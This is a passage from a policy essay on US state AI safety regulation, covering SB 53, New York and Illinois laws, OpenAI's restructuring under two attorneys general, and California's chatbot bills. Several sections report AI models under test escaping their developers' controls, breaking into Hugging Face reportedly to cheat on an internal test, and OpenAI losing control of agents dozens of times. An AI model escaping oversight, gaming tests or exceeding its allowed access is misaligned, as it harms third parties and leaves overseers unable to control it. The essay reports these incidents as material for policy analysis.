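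Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that California should leave the subject to Congress, and he asked a group of experts to advise on what to do instead.

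### What SB 53 requires

The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check those disclosures. In July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would add the report's recommendations to SB 53, which he had already introduced.

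Industry trade groups opposed this bill as well, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying won them concessions that weakened the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

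SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Neither definition depends on where a company is headquartered. The law concerns "catastrophic" risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they test their models for such risks and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

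Some of these duties would work equally well in any large state, and others depend on the developer's presence in California.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it depend on being in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | No, New York and Illinois require it too |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No, any state where the model is on sale could require it |
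| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Not for models on sale, but probably for models still in the laboratory |
| Send the state quarterly summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Large frontier developers | Probably, since these models may have no customers |
| Do not punish safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes, it protects people who work in California |
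| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally | Large frontier developers | Yes, for the same reason |

The whistleblower protection is the clearest home rule in SB 53, but it covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

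California may also have a stronger constitutional position than other states when it regulates AI development. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. That argument is weaker against a state that regulates laboratories on its own territory. But states can also set some rules for products made elsewhere and sold to their residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, although farmers in other states produce almost all the pork that Californians eat.

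Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, although the safety staff it protects can sue employers that retaliate against them. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its revenue, which is $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, so these companies face a much larger potential penalty in Europe than in their home state.

### Safety frameworks before and after January 2026

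Most large developers already had a safety framework when SB 53 took effect. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The same report notes that AI companies had not kept earlier voluntary commitments consistently, so a law that makes them follow their own frameworks could still change their behaviour.

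The best evidence on whether it did comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu traced each commitment through the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. A commitment is any statement that ties the company to a practice, from "we will" to "we may". Zhu recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and also counted new ones.

The table covers one revision by each of six companies, all published after 1 January 2026.

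| Company | Main base | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Commitments strengthened | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | California | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, with its parent company in California | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | California | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | California | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Microsoft | Washington State | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | South Korea | 11 | 4 | 9 |

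The four companies with Californian headquarters or parents weakened, removed or moved 72% of the existing commitments they changed in their frameworks (97 of 134), and Microsoft and Naver did so for 71% (20 of 28). If a home law affected developers more, the two groups would be expected to differ. The comparison is rough because it includes only two companies from outside California, Microsoft also sells in the state, and Naver's earlier version survives only as a summary. It also counts major and minor commitments equally.

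Anthropic offers the clearest example of a response to SB 53. From December 2025 it had a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promises to publish any changes, with reasons, within 30 days, in wording almost identical to SB 53's. Anthropic loosened its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same period. Version 3.0, published in 2026, dropped the company's commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did, and moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework. SB 53 led Anthropic to write a new document and adopt a procedure for announcing changes, but did not stop it from weakening its commitments.

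OpenAI last issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, and published a separate Frontier Governance Framework 13 months after that version. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but its additions may have little to do with California, because developers had been widening their frameworks anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers added sections on manipulation and misaligned AI during 2025.

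Meta made by far the most additions to its framework. Because it had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code, the additions suggest that binding law changed its behaviour where a voluntary code had not. That law could be the EU's AI Act rather than California's, however, since the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

xAI published no explanation of its June 2026 revision, although Zhu counted 44 material changes in it. SB 53 requires a published justification for a "material modification" but does not define the term. Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments, while the law's applies to the framework as a whole, so the missing explanation does not prove a breach.

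Zhu's figures do not show that companies began to promise less, although a law that binds them to their own promises could encourage this. Before January 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, compared with 72% afterwards.

The law did not make changes easier to notice either. Zhu found that, among companies that published their own account of a revision, a reader of that account would have missed the change or its direction for 60% of changes before the law and 67% afterwards. SB 53 requires companies to justify a new framework but not to list what they altered.

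The study has an important weakness. Zhu used Claude, a model made by one of the companies under review, to help classify the changes and to repeat the classification as a check. Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no second person classified the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly disclosed a change. They matched much more often on whether a commitment had become weaker, so those findings are more reliable.

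Published frameworks also don't include everything the law requires companies to report, since quarterly summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports together create a continuous feedback loop. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether that loop has changed what companies do internally.

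### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The group argued that a model at that level needed special safeguards to keep it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

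Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that it required those safeguards only when a model could also work independently over long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

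Before 2026, the dispute would have been over whether a company had kept a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, the attorney general could investigate the alleged breach and seek a fine. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company need only adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it.

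The case depended little on where OpenAI is based. Any state with a similar law could have made the same complaint about a model available to its residents, but only California had such a law in force.

### Why the July escapes did not count

The law's limits became clear in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. OpenAI announced the break-in itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

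The state said that the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

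The first three require harm of a kind that nobody reported at Hugging Face. The fourth comes closest because the models had got past OpenAI's controls, but it also requires deception and evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

California had jurisdiction over OpenAI, its staff and its laboratory, but its law did not cover what had happened there. Wiener has since argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, which would have imposed security and shutdown duties starting before training. Nobody can know whether those duties would have prevented the escape.

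### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which describes the attack on Hugging Face.

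The company's position had changed considerably in two years. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in August 2025 it wrote to Newsom proposing that companies be allowed to satisfy California's rules by signing the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

That change began before the July attack. OpenAI had already supported stronger versions of the law in New York and Illinois, and on 2 June it published a proposal for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, analyses that proposal. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws while Congress argues, and those laws eventually become the national standard. The attack explains the content and timing of the August request better than it explains OpenAI's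 general support for regulation.

One interpretation is that OpenAI had learned a safety lesson. It paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. It said the extra security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before release.

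Another reading is that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which specialises in controlling AI systems, told Fortune that the new rules would cost smaller developers more and could protect established companies from competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI had made a similar argument against heavier rules in its 2025 letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

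That objection is weaker because SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up would be exempt from them unless the legislature lowered the threshold or applied the new duties to every frontier developer. The cost would most likely fall on OpenAI's large rivals, such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI had already paid for much of the extra security, and a rule would make its competitors do the same.

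Such a rule could help OpenAI commercially and also make AI development safer. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. If that is right, even a well-intentioned company that has slowed down needs a rule that binds its rivals. Kimura also thought both the commercial and the safety readings could be true.

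Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gave another reason for caution in the Guardian. He pointed out that certain developers that now favour rules had campaigned, less than a year before, to get rid of most of the states' AI laws. OpenAI has not said whether it will monitor models during training if California does not require it to.

OpenAI's request is only modest evidence that rules where developers are based change their behaviour more than rules elsewhere. OpenAI may have gone to Sacramento because its laboratory is in California, but it also had reason to go there because others had copied California's law. It had also already supported laws in two states where it does much less of its work.

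### New York and Illinois

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California governor's office presented the law as a model for the nation. New York and Illinois, which are home to few frontier developers, have since passed similar laws. This is an example of the de jure California effect.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill first, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the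 result as harmonising directly with existing rules.

This history weakens the explanation that Newsom vetoed a strict bill to protect an industry his state depends on. Hochul had far fewer AI laboratories to protect, and she also removed the strictest part of a bill.

RAISE is still stricter than SB 53 in one respect. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, much like the requirement in SB 1047. California's recent auditing laws create a voluntary scheme for approving auditors and a register of them, but Moses notes that neither requires developers to hire one.

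Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet observe how companies respond. The costs suggest that they will comply. If a developer earned $10 billion a year in the United States, spread evenly by population, Illinois would account for a little under $400 million. Leaving the state would therefore cost far more than an audit, even if the audit cost $10 million. The developer could not easily confine the audit to Illinois either, because it would examine how the whole company manages risk. The 72-hour deadline is also likely to spread, because a company that has prepared a report for New York in three days gains little by withholding the same facts from California for another 12 days.

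If companies comply in this way, two states with few developers will have changed practices in Californian laboratories that California did not change. Unlike SB 53, however, RAISE covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. It might not cover a model still being tested in San Francisco, like those that attacked Hugging Face, unless staff in New York had worked on it.

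The three states also expect Congress to act eventually. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each can accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of its own. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. A developer that chose the federal rule and then broke it would violate state law.

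Reports from two think tanks with different outlooks support this general approach. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, which usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, values SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. It also concedes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is not detached from the subject, as he helped to lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

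### Inspectors inside the laboratory

On 18 September 2026, Newsom responded to the summer's escapes with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials to advise on four changes: auditors stationed in the laboratories, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) observed that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

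The officials reported in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises their advice. They recommended that the state set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also recommended that it be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers do not yet have to follow these recommendations.

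Some of these powers depend much more on location than anything in SB 53. An auditor can work on site in a San Francisco laboratory, and a shutdown order would go to managers and engineers whom California's courts can reach directly, even if the model runs on servers in another state. Limits on how a company uses AI in its own research would apply before any customer was involved. Illinois can require an audit as a condition of doing business there, but would find it harder to supervise a training run in California from day to day. These powers would also give a developer its strongest reason to move, because a new laboratory in another state would put the daily work out of reach of California's inspectors, though the company would still have to meet Illinois's audit requirement.

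## California, Delaware and the restructuring of OpenAI

California also has power over OpenAI through charity law. A nonprofit controls the company, and in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over nonprofits to change how OpenAI reorganised. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, has about a million people, roughly 0.3% of the US population. Its influence cannot have come from the size of its market, so this case separates the effect of being a company's home from the effect of being a large market better than any Californian bill can.

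### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to attract investors such as Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board kept control.

A charity has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, even if another use would earn more. Its intended beneficiaries usually cannot sue when directors break that rule, because there are too many of them and nobody can say exactly who they are, so state attorneys general sue on their behalf.

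Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had this role because OpenAI is incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes her as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the role because the state's law on charities covers those incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing against its co-founder Elon Musk that its principal place of business was in San Francisco and that it was registered in California as an out-of-state nonprofit.

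Neither power depends on where people use ChatGPT. A state where the charity had no operations or assets would have had no comparable say in the restructuring, even if many of its residents were customers.

### What OpenAI wanted

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control and left the nonprofit with a stake in an independent company. Investors disliked the arrangement that had let the nonprofit's board briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI had to finish the change by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

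Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and Bonta also investigated. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, unions and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. The San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, valued them at over $300 billion in *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The same month, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged both attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025). In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI said the coalition's petition rested on "serious misconceptions" (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

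By then OpenAI had already given up the most contested part of the plan, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings attributes this to pressure from her office and Bonta's, and OpenAI also cited its talks with them. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would own about 26% of it, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

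### The October 2025 terms

Both attorneys general cleared the revised plan on 27 and 28 October 2025. Their terms overlap heavily, and some are much firmer than others.

| Term | Delaware | California | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Yes | Yes | The nonprofit's board can choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
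| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Yes | Yes, through the company's charter | A change to the charter |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | Yes | Yes, with a contract to back it | A change to the committee's authority, after notice to California |
| At least two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Yes | Yes | Nothing stated |
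| Notice of changes | Before significant changes in governance | 21 days before a change of control, mission or headquarters | Notice gives no veto |
| Headquarters stay in California | Not among the announced terms | Yes | The boards' legal duties and the mission |

Bonta's terms are in a contract with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It can end only if both sides agree in writing, and any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no penalty, so Bonta would have to ask a judge to make OpenAI comply. Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, on condition that OpenAI made the commitments in the table. Both attorneys general kept their ordinary powers over charities, which may matter more than the documents if a serious dispute arises.

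The safety terms are the firmest because OpenAI also had to write them into its charter and contracts. The safety committee may block a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company.

OpenAI's promise to stay in California is the weakest in the memorandum. It is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. A board that decided California's rules were obstructing the mission could give 21 days' notice and leave. Bonta could use those three weeks to bargain or sue, but the memorandum gives him no right to veto the move.

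### Terms that apply wherever OpenAI sells

OpenAI cannot apply these terms only in certain places. Ring could switch off face recognition in Illinois, and OpenAI limited its age checks to Italy, but a company cannot have one board for California and another for everyone else. If the safety committee halts a model, people in Texas and Japan do not get it either. This is the legal kind of non-divisibility that Bradford described for mergers, and here even a state as small as Delaware could impose it.

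However, the terms determine who makes decisions about safety but not what they must decide. Neither attorney general limited what a model may do, and neither can order the committee to stop a model. If the committee always agrees with management, the agreements will not have changed the models. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company.

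Bonta and Jennings also gained some influence over the product while their review was under way. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The two attorneys general then wrote a joint letter about children's safety (The Center Square, *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*), and Altman met Bonta in September. Bonta told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company had "put some of their top people in a room with us". The memorandum commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers. But OpenAI had announced changes to ChatGPT after the Raine lawsuit, which parents in any state could have brought, so the review was only part of the reason for the changes.

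### The first year

OpenAI has met the one term with a deadline. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The appointment came about six weeks before the one-year deadline and two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by campaigners who oppose the deal, points out that the other nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. Those nine help run the company they are supposed to oversee on the charity's behalf.

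The scorecard overstates the agreement in one place. It says the foundation must staff its safety committee properly, and suggests OpenAI has not done so, but the memorandum contains no such duty. The nearest clause requires the company to lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle disagreements about the amount. The campaigners' underlying worry, that a few part-time directors cannot supervise a company of OpenAI's size, is still reasonable.

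In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 groups, wrote to ask Bonta to reopen the matter, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the scorecard, that evidence included a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and two colleagues held Cerebras shares. The memorandum requires policies on conflicts of interest but does not forbid such deals. Neither attorney general has publicly accused OpenAI of breaching the 2025 terms.

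The attack on Hugging Face led both states to act, though California did not act through the agreement. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and then served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served its own subpoena. On 16 November Bonta sued the foundation and the company.

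The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. Such an order could govern OpenAI's internal tests, which SB 53's reporting rules had missed.

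The memorandum from the 2025 deal promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but the state now alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the promised access did not get the state the facts it wanted when something went wrong. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

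States with no special tie to OpenAI have been just as quick to investigate it. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena over the same attack on 24 August, before Bonta opened his investigation. In June, 42 attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI's user safety and data practices (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A state does not have to be a company's home to investigate it for harm or deception, though it did have to be OpenAI's home to review its corporate form.

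### Who had leverage over whom

In September 2025, while the review was still open, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last ditch effort" if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). India West reports that Bonta's office had been preparing a lawsuit, and that Altman said he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

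Staying in California became part of OpenAI's agreement with Attorney General Rob Bonta. It is the first numbered term of the memorandum, and Bonta relied on all the terms in agreeing not to object. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists it among the concessions he had won, along with safety and the protection of charitable assets. The memorandum's opening also mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, which have no bearing on whether a charity is getting a fair deal.

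Delaware also had an interest in keeping OpenAI. Governor Matt Meyer said he was proud that the company would "continue to call Delaware home" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, four months before reports that it might leave California. That timing counts against explaining the main result as both states accepting weak terms to keep a famous company. Moving would not have solved OpenAI's problem either, since Delaware would have kept its review wherever the offices were, and Bonta could have gone to court over the charity's assets before the company moved.

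OpenAI was also short of time. About $19 billion of funding depended on the new structure, according to The Decoder, and a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past the deadline. The $19 billion is 19,000 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

The possibility that OpenAI would leave California may have had more effect on the details. Two independent directors out of 11 is not many, and a state less worried about losing jobs might have insisted on a majority. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Bonta asked for one.

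### Companies without a charity

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the company. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are ordinary corporations, with no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Delaware corporate law governs several of them, but the state's attorney general has no comparable role when they reorganise.

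Even at OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most power while the company was waiting for clearance. After the deal closed, they had notices, meetings and the option of going to court. Founders who have watched the review can avoid a similar one by not setting up a charity.

Anthropic comes closest to OpenAI in legal form, but Delaware has no similar power over it. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit arm now is, but no charity controls it. Only shareholders can sue over how its directors weigh the public purpose against returns, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders can also vote to give up its public benefit status.

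Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar power to appoint directors. But Anthropic designed the trust itself, and a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the arrangement without asking Delaware's attorney general.

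## Threats to leave and actual departures: California's chatbot bills and Palantir in Colorado

OpenAI executives discussed leaving California in 2025 because of a review of the company's structure, but companies and trade groups have also warned of departures over ordinary AI bills. Those warnings support the objection that a state with strict rules for its own developers mostly gets lobbying, and that if it passes the law anyway, the company moves and the state loses both the jobs and its influence.

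### The warning over SB 1047

On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom later vetoed. Kwon warned that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about enlarging its San Francisco offices because it was unsure how the state would regulate AI.

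As Wiener replied, leaving would not have freed a company from the bill. But a threat to leave can still influence a governor, because the state would lose jobs and taxes whether or not the company gained anything by going. A company can also open its next office in another state, which is cheaper than moving its headquarters, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have done so anyway.

OpenAI did not leave. By the end of 2024 it had leased about 315,000 more square feet in San Francisco. Newsom had vetoed the bill by then, so the lease does not show how OpenAI would have reacted if it had become law.

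SB 53 is a better test because Newsom signed it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, though OpenAI had promised California's attorney general that it would stay. SB 53 also required little that the large developers weren't already doing, so it gave them little reason to leave. The fact that they stayed does not show that they would also accept inspectors in their laboratories.

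The nearest thing to a departure is the February 2026 merger of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with his rocket company SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas. The merger gave xAI a Texan parent, but xAI's main offices were in Palo Alto, California, at the time.

Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters out of California. He blamed a state law that stops schools from requiring teachers to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. The law placed no duties on SpaceX. An owner can therefore move a company because of a state's politics in general, and a legislature can't prevent that by softening its AI bills.

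### Three chatbot bills

Campaigners think threats to leave worked better against California's legislation in 2025. The Los Angeles Times article *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) describes companies telling policymakers that other states wanted their investment and jobs. It also claims that large technology companies are particularly sensitive to California's rules because so many have their headquarters there and must obey them. But most of those rules also bind companies based elsewhere, so the sensitivity needs another explanation, such as executives' closeness to the legislature.

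The article's main example is AB 1064, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on companion chatbots, which talk like a friend or partner. The bill would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. TechNet, a technology trade group, ran social media advertisements warning that the bill would harm innovation and make students fall behind, and asking the public to demand a veto.

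Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, saying that such broad restrictions might keep children from using these tools at all. He didn't mention jobs or departures, so the veto fits the campaigners' account but does not prove it.

On the same day, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a weaker bill by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind children to take a break at least every three hours, and to take steps against sexual images. Legislators had removed a ban on reward features that encourage compulsive use and a requirement for outside audits, and several child-safety groups withdrew their support. The bill kept a provision letting people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar provision made Illinois's biometric law expensive to ignore.

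Threats to leave did not stop California from tightening its chatbot rules. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which is stricter than SB 243. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law requires companies to limit the time minors spend with a chatbot, build in mental health resources and write safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and a company that fails to act could face legal liability. Legislators named the law after Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI.

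OpenAI supported the bill. In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) endorsed independent audits, a requirement that legislators had dropped a year earlier and since revived. It also endorsed duties to determine users' ages, assess risks before offering a product to young people and limit targeted advertising.

By then, OpenAI was facing lawsuits over users' deaths, and in January 2026 it had joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a ballot measure on the same subject. California's legislature can't easily amend a measure that voters have passed, so both sides had reasons to negotiate a bill instead.

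The letter also shows what OpenAI wanted from the negotiations. The company thanked legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. It insisted that AI is not social media and contrasted SB 1119 with legislation on addictive feeds. Newsom signed a law of that kind, AB 1709, on the same day as SB 1119. It requires social media companies to drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. In 2026 OpenAI lobbied to shape a bill it expected to pass, whereas the industry had campaigned to stop AB 1064.

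### What the chatbot companies changed

OpenAI's products already had many of the protections in SB 1119. The company's letter describes ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to users it identifies as 13 to 17. These users get stronger default limits on content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, as well as quiet hours and break reminders. OpenAI's rules for them also forbid its models to engage in romance, encourage emotional dependence or claim to be human. Parents can manage settings and receive notifications in high-risk situations.

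OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine lawsuit and before any of the three bills reached its final outcome. It offered them well beyond California.

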